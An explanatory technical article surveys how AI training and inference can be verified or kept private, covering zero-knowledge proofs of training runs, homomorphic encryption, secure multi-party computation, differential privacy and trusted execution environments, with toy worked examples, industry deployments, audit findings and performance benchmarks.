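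Training repeats one step many times. The system runs a batch of examples through the network and measures the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient g, which states how the loss would change with each weight. Finally, it updates the weights, in the simplest case by

W_new = W − η·g,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The backward pass also consists mainly of matrix multiplications, so sumcheck applies to it as well. But the prover has to account for many more intermediate values than for a single answer.

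Researchers have therefore started with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning. It keeps a model's weight matrices fixed and trains only two thin matrices for each, whose product is added to the original. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 81,920 numbers instead of about 26 million. VeriLoRA, one of the systems that Xia and colleagues review, proves individual LoRA steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Because the large matrices don't change, the developer has to commit to them only once, but every proof must still cover the computation through the whole network.

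To prove an entire run, the developer has to link the steps by showing that the weights at the end of each step match those at the start of the next. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) combines the individual proofs into one certificate for the whole run through recursion, in which a new proof shows that the verifier would accept the earlier ones. The developer also commits to the dataset in advance and proves that it selected each batch by a fixed rule, so it cannot quietly leave out data. If every link holds, the final model came from the declared starting model and the committed data alone. These results come from an unreviewed preprint and need independent confirmation. The certificate gives no information about the data used to train the starting model, which somebody else may have trained.

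### Proposals for frontier training runs

Governments are particularly interested in the largest training runs. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but regulators depend on developers to report the number. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to check such reports.

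Before training starts, the developer publishes a commitment to the architecture, the dataset and the initial weights. The commitment uses Merkle trees, which hash pieces of data in pairs until a single value remains, so the developer can later prove that one piece belongs to the whole without revealing the rest. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. An auditor's device also records hashes of the traffic between the computers. Without this independent record, a developer could invent a consistent set of values for a training run that never took place.

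The auditor can then challenge the developer to prove a particular step. The developer loads the stored weights, repeats the step on its GPUs and passes the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that can prove that it ran another program correctly. The virtual machine checks that the values match the published hashes. To keep the proof small, it then recalculates only a random selection of them, such as one entry of a matrix product.

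Most proof systems for neural networks use integers, but this one would reproduce the GPU's own 16-bit arithmetic, including rounding. Training would therefore have to be deterministic, meaning that repeating a step gives exactly the same bits. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all the changes would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model like Llama 3.1. Most of the increase would come from making training deterministic. Storing the weights from the last 100 steps would take 81 TB, which is modest for a cluster that can train such a model.

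The design loses some of the independence from hardware that makes zero-knowledge proofs attractive, because somebody has to install the recording device and protect it from tampering. The device records only traffic between computers, not between the GPUs inside one, and it cannot detect a second training run on a cluster that the developer never declared.

The first version would cover only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It would exclude reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important at the frontier, but they think all three could be added without a redesign. They think a deployable proof of concept is possible within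 about three years. Nobody has yet built the full system, and the paper lists 13 open problems. The central one is how to match the data that travels over the network with the values inside the model.

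## The case for computing on data that stays encrypted

A zero-knowledge proof can show a hospital that the right model summarised its patient's letter, but the provider still reads the letter. Supporters of encrypted computation think a server is safe only if it never holds the data unencrypted, because then a curious employee, a hacker or a court that demands the logs can't read the data. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict standard under which only the client can read the prompt and the answer.

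The hospital could meet this standard by running the model on its own computers, but the model's owner may not release the weights, and many users lack the hardware (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, 2026). Cryptography offers two ways to get similar privacy on someone else's machines. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. The server returns an encrypted answer that only the holder of the secret key can read (de Castro, Escudero and colleagues, *EncryptedLLM*). In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several parties each hold a piece of the data that is meaningless by itself, and they compute the result together. Isolated hardware, the main alternative, has to decrypt the data inside the chip.

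### Encryption that allows arithmetic

Craig Gentry described the first plausible FHE scheme in 2009. Encrypted language models mostly use a later one, CKKS, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It suits neural networks because it works with approximate real numbers.

A toy version with single numbers shows the idea. Let the modulus be 100,000 and the secret key s = 123. To encrypt 1.5, the client multiplies it by a scaling factor of 1,000 and adds a small random error, say 2, which gives 1,502. It then picks a random number a, say 4,321, and sends the pair (a, b), where

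b = 1,502 − a·s.

Since a·s = 531,483, which is 31,483 modulo 100,000, b is 70,019. Anyone who knows s can add a·s to b, which gives 1,502 modulo 100,000, and divide by 1,000 to get 1.502. Without the error, an attacker who had guessed the message behind one pair could usually solve for s. In the real scheme, a, b and s are polynomials, typically with 65,536 coefficients, and cryptographers believe that nobody can recover s from such noisy pairs. Pindado, Spendlhofer and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK of Private Deep Neural Network Inference with Approximate Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that FHE is secure against quantum computers but makes the data much larger.

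The server adds two encrypted numbers by adding their pairs, which it can do without s. If (2,500, 94,499) encrypts 2 with an error of −1, the sum is (6,821, 64,518), which decrypts to 3.501.

Polynomials also allow packing. One ciphertext of this size has 32,768 slots, each holding a number, and every addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once. The server can also rotate the slots. Take the neuron from the sumcheck example, with inputs (1, 2, 3, 4) and weights (5, 6, 7, 8). The inputs are encrypted, but the server knows the weights:

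1. It multiplies slot by slot, which gives (5, 12, 21, 32).
2. It rotates a copy by two places to (21, 32, 5, 12) and adds it, which gives (26, 44, 26, 44).
3. It rotates a copy by one place to (44, 26, 44, 26) and adds it, which gives (70, 70, 70, 70).

Every slot now contains the encrypted answer, 70. A matrix multiplication consists of many such steps, and engineers work hard to arrange the numbers so that few rotations are needed. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that under an earlier scheme, preparing the weights in the right arrangement took more time than any other part of the matrix multiplications.

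### What a multiplication uses up

Attention requires the server to multiply encrypted numbers with each other, because queries and keys both depend on the prompt. Multiplying the two decryption formulas gives

(a₁s + b₁)(a₂s + b₂) = a₁a₂s² + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + b₁b₂.

The result contains s², so it is no longer a pair. The client sends the server an evaluation key in advance, which is essentially an encryption of s² under s. The server uses this key to turn the result back into a pair, which takes a lot of computation.

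The scaling factor causes a second problem. In the toy example, 1,502 × 1,999 = 3,002,498. The scale is now a million instead of a thousand, and the number no longer fits below the modulus of 100,000. The client therefore has to start with a much larger modulus, say 10¹⁴. After each multiplication, the server divides the ciphertext by 1,000. This restores the scale (3,002 stands for 3.002) but also shrinks the modulus to 10¹¹, then 10⁸, then 10⁵, which is too small for a fourth multiplication.

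A ciphertext's level is the number of multiplications it can still undergo. Fan and colleagues use a chain of 37 levels. Adding more would require a larger modulus, which weakens the encryption unless the polynomials also become longer. A larger scaling factor would give more precision but use up the modulus faster.

A model with 32 layers needs many more multiplications in a row than this, so the server has to restore the levels along the way. This is called bootstrapping. The server first reinterprets the ciphertext under a large modulus. Decryption would now give t = m + k·q, where m is the message, q the old modulus and k an unknown whole number. The server has to remove k·q using only additions and multiplications. Han and Ki (2019), in *Better Bootstrapping for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, recount that the first method for CKKS used a sine function, which repeats itself at regular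 intervals:

(q/2π) · sin(2πt/q) ≈ m, if m is small compared with q.

If q = 100 and t = 302, the formula gives 1.995, close to the correct value of 2. If t = 320, it gives 15.1 instead of 20. Values therefore have to be small before bootstrapping.

The server must also approximate the sine with a polynomial. *Improved Bootstrapping for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Chen, Chillotti and Song, 2018) introduced a more accurate polynomial, but some error remains. Bootstrapping also consumes many of the levels it restores. According to Lim and colleagues, it often becomes the main bottleneck in encrypted inference.

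### Softmax and normalization as polynomials

CKKS has no exponentials, divisions, square roots or comparisons, so softmax and normalization have to become polynomials too. Lim and colleagues describe two useful tricks. The first approximates the exponential by

exp(x) ≈ (1 + x/2ᵏ)^(2ᵏ),

which takes k squarings. For x = −1 and k = 7, it gives 0.366, while the true value is 0.368. The second, Newton's method, finds 1/a by repeatedly improving a guess:

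new guess = guess · (2 − a · guess).

For a = 4 and a first guess of 0.2, the next values are 0.24, 0.2496 and 0.2499994. Each round takes two multiplications in a row, so it uses two levels.

For softmax, both Fan's team and the developers of the Llama-2 system described below start from a method by Cho and colleagues. It shrinks the scores by repeated halving, so that a simple polynomial can approximate the exponential, and then undoes each halving with the identity

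softmax(2x)_i = softmax(x)_i² / Σ_j softmax(x)_j².

If the softmax of the halved scores is (0.6, 0.4), the squares are 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing them by their sum, 0.52, gives (0.69, 0.31), the softmax of the original scores. Each round of squaring and dividing needs only one division per row of scores, so the server can do the divisions in separate, small ciphertexts and bootstrap only those.

Ordinary software subtracts the largest score before it applies the exponential, to keep the numbers manageable. Under CKKS, finding the largest score would take a lot of computation, so the server subtracts a fixed estimate based on test data. Fan and colleagues also use test data to measure the input ranges of the other functions, and they add a 20% margin. An unusual prompt can still push an input outside its range, where a polynomial may give wildly wrong values, and the server cannot detect this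 because everything is encrypted. An engineer would need to know how often this happens before relying on such a system.

### Rare large activations

The wider the range of inputs, the higher the degree of polynomial needed. Fan and colleagues give a bound for the degree that is sufficient:

d ≥ h · (C/τ)^(1/s),

where h is half the width of the range, τ the permitted error, and C and s depend on how smooth the function is. By this bound, a range a hundred times as wide calls for a polynomial of a hundred times the degree, although some functions need less. A higher degree means more multiplications and more levels. Because an operation acts on all slots at once, one extreme value in a single slot makes the calculation more expensive for all of them. Extreme values also make bootstrapping less precise.

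Language models produce such values regularly. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park et al., 2026) reports that the largest input to the normalization steps in Llama-2-7B was 2,244. The paper's implementation handles these values in two ways, neither of which requires retraining.

One cause is that certain special tokens attract a lot of attention and produce huge values when the model first processes them. Park and colleagues place such tokens in front of every prompt. These tokens are the same for all users and contain no secrets, so the server can compute their keys and values once, without encryption, and store them. The largest normalization input fell to 7.65. The softmax value fell much less, from 39.2 to 32.8.

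The other cause is that a few positions in the model's vectors are consistently larger than the rest. Park and colleagues rotate the vectors to spread these values out. For example, a rotation can turn (0, 0, 0, 8) into (4, −4, −4, 4), which has the same length but a maximum half as large. They build the reverse rotation into the next weight matrix, so the model's output does not change. The two methods work best together. The largest output of one matrix in the feed-forward part fell from 311 to 12.1 with the extra tokens alone, 14.9 with rotation alone and 1.9 with both.

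Controlling the ranges allowed Park and colleagues to approximate the exponential with a degree-15 polynomial and reduce the main part of softmax from 13 levels to 8.

To find out how much precision the model needs, they simulated the errors of CKKS in ordinary software. With errors of about one part in 4,096, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.49, the same as the normal model. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.) When Fan and colleagues ran their polynomials for Llama-3-8B without encryption, perplexity rose slightly, from 12.67 to 12.79. This test used only eight short texts, and their paper still has a placeholder for the encrypted model's perplexity. In a separate test, three encrypted runs on the same prompt all gave the expected next token.

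*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 20 CKKS systems for language models, also concludes that good polynomial approximations preserve accuracy on models up to Llama-3-8B. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the polynomials are accurate enough, but less about how errors accumulate over a long encrypted answer.

### Public and encrypted parts of a prompt

Modern prompts are long because they include earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning. Park's team considers it impractical to encrypt all of this, and encrypts only the sensitive part. In an example from the team's slides, a user looks for a traditional tea house in Taipei. The user and the model discuss preferences without encryption. Only the last message is encrypted, which says that the user will be near Yongkang Street between 14:00 and 16:00.

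The implementation handles up to 4,096 prompt tokens, of which the last 128 are encrypted. It works in three stages:

1. The server runs the public tokens through the model in the normal way and fills the KV cache with their keys and values.
2. It processes the encrypted tokens, which can draw on the public cache as well as on each other.
3. It generates the answer under encryption.

The private tokens have to come last because any token after a private one would depend on it and would also have to be encrypted.

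The split saves less work in attention than one might expect, because each private token still needs an encrypted score for every token before it. With 128 private tokens in a prompt of 4,096, there are up to 32 times as many encrypted scores as with the 128 tokens alone. But most of the scores come from multiplying encrypted queries by the unencrypted keys of public tokens, which takes much less work than multiplying two encrypted values. Park and colleagues designed their matrix multiplication and softmax so that this part of attention needs almost no bootstrapping.

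The user has to decide which parts of the prompt are sensitive, and can get this wrong. In the tea house example, the server still learns what the user likes and which city they are in. The hospital could leave its instructions and general medical guidelines public and encrypt the patient's letter, but a letter of more than 128 tokens would exceed the tested limit. Al Badawi and colleagues found that only 20% of the implementations they surveyed keep the entire prompt encrypted and the model unmodified.

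Generating text adds another difficulty, because either the client or the server must choose the next token after each pass. The client could decrypt the scores, choose a token and send it back encrypted, but it would have to stay online and do this for every token. To choose the token without the client, the server has to compare or sample from tens of thousands of encrypted scores. Park and colleagues leave this step out and refer to methods by others. Lim and colleagues describe several such methods, but say nobody has yet combined them with a private cache and an encrypted first layer in one system. In *SoK*, a survey that also covers models that look up documents, Yaluhin (2026) similarly finds that no design yet keeps a whole pipeline confidential from query to answer.

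Andreoletti and colleagues call FHE a "principled long-term endpoint" but recommend secure hardware for now, largely because encrypted inference is still much slower than normal inference. Al Badawi and colleagues estimate that it is about 10,000 times slower.

### Splitting a secret between servers

MPC usually starts with secret sharing. To share the number 7 between two servers modulo 101, the client picks a random number, say 58, and gives it to server A. It gives server B 50, because 58 + 50 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. Neither server learns anything about the secret from its own share, because for every possible secret there is a matching share that the other server might hold.

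The client also shares the number 9, as 30 and 80. To add the two secrets, each server adds its own shares. A gets 88, and B gets 130, which is 29 modulo 101. These add up to 117, which is 16 modulo 101, the correct sum of 7 and 9. To multiply a secret by a public number, each server multiplies its own share by that number. If the weights are public, the servers can therefore do all the weight multiplications in a model without exchanging any messages.

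Multiplying two secrets is harder, because x·y includes products of A's shares with B's. *SecureRouter* (2026), a system that chooses between models under MPC, uses the standard solution, the Beaver triple. Before the computation, the servers receive shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. To multiply x = 7 by y = 9 with the triple (3, 4, 12), they proceed as follows:

1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y.
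2. The servers exchange the results and add them. Both now know that x − a = 4 and y − b = 5.
3. They calculate shares of the product from

x·y = c + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + (x − a)·(y − b) = 12 + 16 + 15 + 20 = 63.

No server sees 12, 16 or 15. Suppose A's shares of a, b and c are 20, 90 and 33, and B's are 84, 15 and 80. A calculates 33 + 4·90 + 5·20 + 20 = 513, which is 8 modulo 101. B calculates 80 + 4·15 + 5·84 = 560, which is 55 modulo 101. Only A adds the public term 20, so that it is counted once. The shares 8 and 55 add up to 63.

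The servers learn nothing about 7 and 9 from the numbers 4 and 5, because a and b are random and neither server knows them. But each triple can be used only once. If the servers reused a = 3 to multiply a secret 11, they would see the differences 4 and 8 and learn that the new secret is 4 larger than the first. *FuseFSS* (2026), a method for the non-linear steps, rules out such reuse for this reason.

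Large models therefore need a huge supply of fresh random material. A separate dealer can produce it, but a dealer who sees the public differences can work out the secrets. Without a dealer, the servers have to produce the material jointly using other cryptographic protocols, which takes more work.

### Why non-linear functions need many messages

The servers can do thousands of independent multiplications at once and send all the differences in one message, but they have to wait when one step depends on the result of another.

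To apply ReLU, for example, the servers have to compute whether x is negative. Modulo 101, the numbers from 51 to 100 can stand for negative ones. If A holds 58, B's share might be 50, which makes x = 7, or 36, which makes x = 94 and so stands for −7. Neither server can tell the sign from its own share. One solution is to convert x into shares of its binary digits by adding the two shares as one would on paper. Each carry depends on the digits and the carry before it, so the servers have to multiply secret bits and exchange messages several times in sequence, even with circuits that shorten the sequence.

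Softmax is harder to compute on encrypted data because it combines comparisons, to find the largest score, with exponentials and a division. The model repeats these operations in every layer for every token. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026), which calls MPC and FHE "the gold standard for security", attributes much of their overhead to such functions.

Other protocols reduce the number of rounds. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes how protocols commonly combine secret sharing for linear steps with garbled circuits for the rest. In a garbled circuit, one party encrypts the truth table of every logic gate. The other party can decrypt only one row of each table, which gives it a key for the next gate but doesn't reveal whether that key stands for 0 or 1. Garbled circuits need few rounds of communication but send a lot of data.

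*FuseFSS* uses function secret sharing, which splits the function itself. The servers reveal only the input x plus a random mask, and each then uses a prepared key to calculate its share of the answer. This also saves rounds of communication, but the servers need new keys for every use.

### Servers that collude or cheat

If the two servers combine their shares, 58 and 50, they learn the secret, and the user has no way to notice. Most two-server proposals, including *FuseFSS*, assume that this does not happen. The assumption is more convincing if the servers belong to companies with different owners in different countries than if they run in the same data centre, where a single hacker or court order could reach both.

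More servers can make collusion harder. In Shamir's method, the secret is the value at zero of a random polynomial. With a straight line such as 7 + 20z, server 1 gets 27, server 2 gets 47 and server 3 gets 67. Any two servers can draw the line and find the secret, 7, while one alone learns nothing. With a polynomial of degree t, recovering the secret takes t + 1 servers. A higher degree protects against larger groups of colluding servers, but requires more servers to stay online.

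FHE does not need this assumption because only the client has the key. Any number of servers can compare ciphertexts without learning the prompt. However, MPC can also hide the weights if the model's owner secret-shares them among the servers. In Fan and colleagues' system, the server holds the weights unencrypted, so FHE protects the hospital from the machine operator but does not protect the model's owner.

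In their basic form, both tools guarantee privacy only against semi-honest servers, and they don't guarantee a correct answer. If B reports 56 instead of 55 in the multiplication above, the result is 64, and neither A nor the client can tell that it is wrong. Protocols against malicious servers add a tag to every secret, equal to the secret multiplied by a secret key. The servers hold only shares of the key and the tags. If the key is 6, the tag for 63 is 378, which is 75 modulo 101. A server that adds 1 to the value would have to add 6 to the tag, but it doesn't know the key, so it has only a 1 in 101 chance of guessing correctly. Real systems use much larger numbers, which makes that chance far smaller. The tags require more computation and more messages.

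Some protocols address particular kinds of cheating. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) cites Muse, which protects against malicious clients, and Fantastic Four, which lets four parties tolerate a cheater as long as most of them are honest.

Under plain FHE, a server can ignore the prompt. In the toy scheme, the pair (0, 3,000) decrypts to 3 under any key, so the server can make up an answer without knowing the key. More realistically, it could substitute a smaller model. Fan and colleagues exclude malicious servers and side channels from their guarantee. The client could ask for a zero-knowledge proof that the server computed correctly, but the proof would have to cover every operation on ciphertexts, including bootstrapping, and there are far more of these than operations in the model itself.

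A provider that can't read prompts also can't check them for misuse. It could run a safety filter under encryption, but only the client could read the result.

### What the answer reveals

Even a perfect protocol gives someone the answer, and the answer can reveal secrets. Suppose two hospitals use MPC to find out how many patients they have with a rare disease. If the total is 30 and the first hospital has 10, it knows the second has 20. The owner of a language model has a similar problem. *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) describes the goal of private inference as keeping the weights secret from the user "apart from the final inference results". If the model memorised a patient's letter during training, those results may include the letter. A user can also collect many answers and train a copy of the model on them.

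Differential privacy limits what outputs reveal about any one person in a dataset. It requires randomness in the computation M, such that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The smaller ε is, the less the output can depend on that person. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain diagnosis. The count is 41 if Ana has it and 40 if she does not, so anyone who knows every other patient's diagnosis can work out hers from the exact count. The hospital can instead add random noise from a suitable distribution, which typically shifts the count by a few patients. With ε = 0.5, any published number is at most 1.65 times as likely if Ana has the diagnosis as if she does not. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that she has it can become at most 62% sure.

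Developers can train a model in a similar way by limiting each training example's influence on the gradient and adding noise. Too much noise makes the model worse. The protection also weakens with every release, because the values of ε add up. After ten releases with ε = 0.5 each, the factor has grown from 1.65 to 148.

Differential privacy protects the people in the training data, and only to the degree that ε specifies. It does little to stop a user from copying the model's capabilities, because copying relies on the model's general behaviour rather than any one person's data. It also cannot hide a patient's letter from whoever receives a summary of it, because a summary that barely depended on the letter would be useless.

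## The case for attested secure hardware

With fully homomorphic encryption, nobody at the provider decrypts the hospital's letter, but the server does thousands of times more work. A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids most of the extra work. The processor decrypts the letter and computes on it normally, while its circuits block everyone else on the machine, including the operator, from accessing the memory that holds the letter.

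Supporters argue that this gives most of the protection people want, at almost full speed, on hardware they can rent today. The same isolation protects the owner's weights, and a signed report shows which software is running, so the provider cannot quietly replace it. Zero-knowledge proofs can also show which model produced an answer, but they slow inference by several orders of magnitude, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written programs. Newer ones can run ordinary software unchanged because they isolate an entire virtual machine, called a confidential VM. But users have to trust the chip's maker, and the chip has to withstand physical and side-channel attacks.

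### From the chip factory to the answer

Suppose the letter goes to a server with an Intel processor that can create confidential VMs and an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. At the factory, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU, and no software on the machine can read it. NVIDIA also vouches for the matching public key, so outsiders can check that a signature came from the chip.

When the confidential VM starts, the hardware measures the software. It hashes each component before the component runs and combines the result with what is already in a register:

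new value = hash(old value, next component).

A toy version replaces the hash with 10 · (old value) + (component), modulo 101. If the firmware, operating system and inference software have the values 12, 40 and 7, the register goes from 0 to 12, then to 59, and ends at 92. If the operator changes the operating system from 40 to 41, the register ends at 1. Under this rule, the operator could hide the change by also changing the last component to 98, which brings the register back to 92. With a real hash function, nobody knows how to find such a replacement.

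The VM also generates a fresh key pair and keeps the private key secret. The hardware then signs an attestation report containing the final measurements, the VM's public key and a random number the client has just chosen. Without the public key in the report, the operator could forward a genuine report with his own key attached and decrypt whatever the hospital sent. Without the random number, he could replay an old report.

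Someone must then compare the measurements with reference values for approved software. NVIDIA offers a service that checks the GPU's and the processor's reports together against known-good values. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the model's owner uses the result. The weights arrive at the server encrypted, and a key server releases the decryption key only after the check succeeds. The hospital's software can rely on the same check before it encrypts the letter with the VM's public key. The check usually happens once at startup, so it does not delay each request.

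The VM decrypts the letter and converts it into tokens. Because the connection to the GPU runs outside both chips, the processor encrypts the tokens again before sending them. The GPU decrypts them, runs the model in its own protected memory and returns the result by the same route. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, up to eight GPUs can share a model and encrypt the traffic between them. The VM encrypts the answer for the hospital, and a well-designed server then erases the letter and the KV cache. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for such services, points out that an attacker can reconstruct a prompt from the cache.

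Attestation identifies the approved software but does not show that it is trustworthy. A program that copies every prompt into a log still has a valid measurement. NVIDIA lists application bugs among the risks its design does not cover, along with operators switching off the machine. Someone still has to examine what the program does. A machine-checked proof could help, but existing services rely on inspection and audits.

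### Who can inspect the code

Three large consumer services now work roughly this way. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests too complex for an iPhone. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones, and Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages. In September 2026, the Canadian company Cohere added a confidential version of Model Vault, its service for businesses, at no extra charge. Anthropic has published a research sketch of a similar system.

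Apple publishes the compiled programs that run on its servers. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also offers researchers tools, documentation and rewards for finding faults. Outsiders can therefore confirm which software is running, but they cannot rebuild it, because much of the source code and the build process are not public, according to *OpenPcc*.

Google publishes much less. Its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a public ledger containing hashes of the binaries. Readers can use them to tell when Google changes a program, but not what the program does. Google plans to open more of the code and binaries to inspection.

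For WhatsApp, the outside company Cloudflare keeps a log of the signed TEE images and of hashes of the instructions Meta gives the language model, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). Meta promises in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that any attempt to weaken the confidentiality guarantee will either make the system stop or become publicly discoverable. An outside log helps make such attempts discoverable, because Meta can't keep a special version of the software for certain users without leaving a trace.

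Cohere plans to open-source the software that serves its models so that auditors can check that it does not log or leak data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The OpenPcc prototype is already open source and runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. In the *OpenPcc* paper's comparison of seven designs, only OpenPcc gets full marks on every property, though its own developers did the grading.

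### What the user's device checks

An iPhone sends data only to servers running software that Apple has cryptographically approved. On Apple's own chips, Apple also vouches for the hardware, so the company that runs the service is the one that certifies it. *OpenPcc* treats this as a serious weakness. (The paper makes the same objection to Google, although its table gives Google full marks for separating the two roles.)

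Apple has begun to address the problem. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes running the service on Google's cloud as well, with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Attestation for any component that could leak user data if compromised depends on at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's stolen signing key would not be enough to forge a report. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the fleet, which makes it harder to slip in a doctored machine. It is phasing in the full set of protections during a preview period.

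Google's check is less direct. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by the security company NCC Group, trace it back from the phone:

1. The phone's software contains a public key and encrypts requests so that only someone with the private key can read them.
2. A Google service called Keystore holds the private key and uses it only for servers with a valid token.
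3. Borg Prime, which manages the programs on Google's network, issues a token after it has checked the server's attestation report.

The phone's user therefore relies on Google to check Google's hardware. If Borg Prime issued a token to a doctored server, the phone could not detect it. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence directly.

WhatsApp checks an attestation report when it sets up its encrypted connection. Apple, Google and Meta also send requests through relays that other companies operate, so their own servers don't receive the user's IP address. Someone who broke into a server would therefore have trouble finding a particular person's messages.

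In Cohere's system, Intel Trust Authority, a service run by the processor's maker, compares the confidential VM's measurements with approved values. The customer receives an attestation report with every answer. Kerner notes that it is not entirely clear whether verification happens for every request or only when the VM starts.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a design in which a small trusted program, the loader, decrypts data and passes it to the AI chip. The rest of the inference server never sees the data in readable form, so engineers can change it often without putting confidentiality at risk. The check on code is internal to Anthropic, since the loader runs only programs that several engineers have reviewed and an internal server has signed. A separate API server also has to decrypt prompts, but the sketch doesn't cover that server's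 security. A key server decides which machines get the decryption keys, and Anthropic is exploring whether outside parties could run their own key servers.

The loader is necessary because not all AI chips support confidential computing. The accompanying white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), discusses attaching a chip without this support to a TEE on the main processor, but the connection between the two is then a weak point. Anthropic says it would still rely on its cloud providers to secure the data centres and the software that separates virtual machines, so the design does not yet protect against a malicious cloud provider.

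Anthropic is at least as interested in protecting its weights as in protecting its users' prompts. For models whose theft would be very dangerous, the white paper suggests keeping the weights inside TEEs from the start of training, so that even their owner cannot read them directly. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts with about 70% confidence that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027.

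### What the auditors found

Google hired NCC Group for 100 person-days of review. The most notable problems were of low severity or hard to exploit. For example, careful timing of messages at the relay might reveal which user had sent a request. Google replied that in practice traffic from many users hides the pattern. Anderson and colleagues concluded that users are well protected from malicious employees, and that their data is at risk only if Google "as a whole organization" decides to expose it. They consider this risk unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the data. The review did not cover the AMD-based confidential computing platform or the phone apps.

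Meta's auditors found more serious problems. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of high severity. One of the eight was that attestation reports had no guarantee of freshness, which the random number provides in the example above. Two less severe issues involved changes of encryption keys that could have revealed who was sending a request. A server that gives one person a different key from everybody else can recognise that person's messages even when they come through a relay. Meta fixed most of the 28 issues before launch, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws*. NCC Group spent another 115 person-days on the same system and found it strong overall, but warned about critical dependencies and remaining ways to attack it (summarised in CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security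 audit but with asterisks*).

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) describes Apple's announced design as far better than many existing ones. But it adds that Apple can keep its promise not to retain personal data only if the system is used for inference, since a model trained on the data would retain some of it.

I find the Meta audit the most informative. It shows that a large company with skilled engineers can make mistakes in attestation itself, and that outsiders can catch them. It's also a reason to be wary of designs that outsiders haven't examined.

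Unlike a provider that uses FHE, Google can also act on the result of a safety filter. Before an answer reaches the user, a filter checks that it complies with Google's policies and doesn't include copyrighted material. The filter runs in an enclave, so it can read the answer even though Google's employees cannot.

### How much speed it costs

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) describes the most independent test. Wang, Waqas and Smith work for Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, which does not make the chips. They rented a server with one H100 from Google Cloud and ran two models with confidential mode on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports results from a machine with eight newer B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an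 interest in good results. NVIDIA tested its own B300.

| Test | Model and set-up | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, one H100, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, one H100, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid (interested party) | MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s, tuned software | about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid (interested party) | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s, tuned software | about 3% |
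| NVIDIA (vendor) | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, B300 server, prompts of 1,024 tokens | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA (vendor) | the same, prompts of 8,192 tokens | 1.0–3.6% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by the slower speed, whereas the table uses the normal speed, as the other tests appear to do. Users also waited 21.8% longer for the first token with the smaller model and 27.8% longer with the larger one. Under heavy load, the larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15–25% more capacity for similar servers, then measuring the actual workload.

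Asad and Grunseid attribute almost all of the extra time to communication. The GPU's arithmetic is as fast as before. A processor controls a GPU by sending it many small commands, and in confidential mode it has to encrypt each one. In their test, sending a command took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, and producing a token can take well over a hundred commands. A test program with about 181 commands per step took 6,358 microseconds per step in confidential mode and 2,644 in normal mode, or 2.4 times as long. But software can record the whole sequence once and then launch it with a single command. The step then took 2,589 microseconds in confidential mode and 2,500 in normal mode, a difference of less than 4%.

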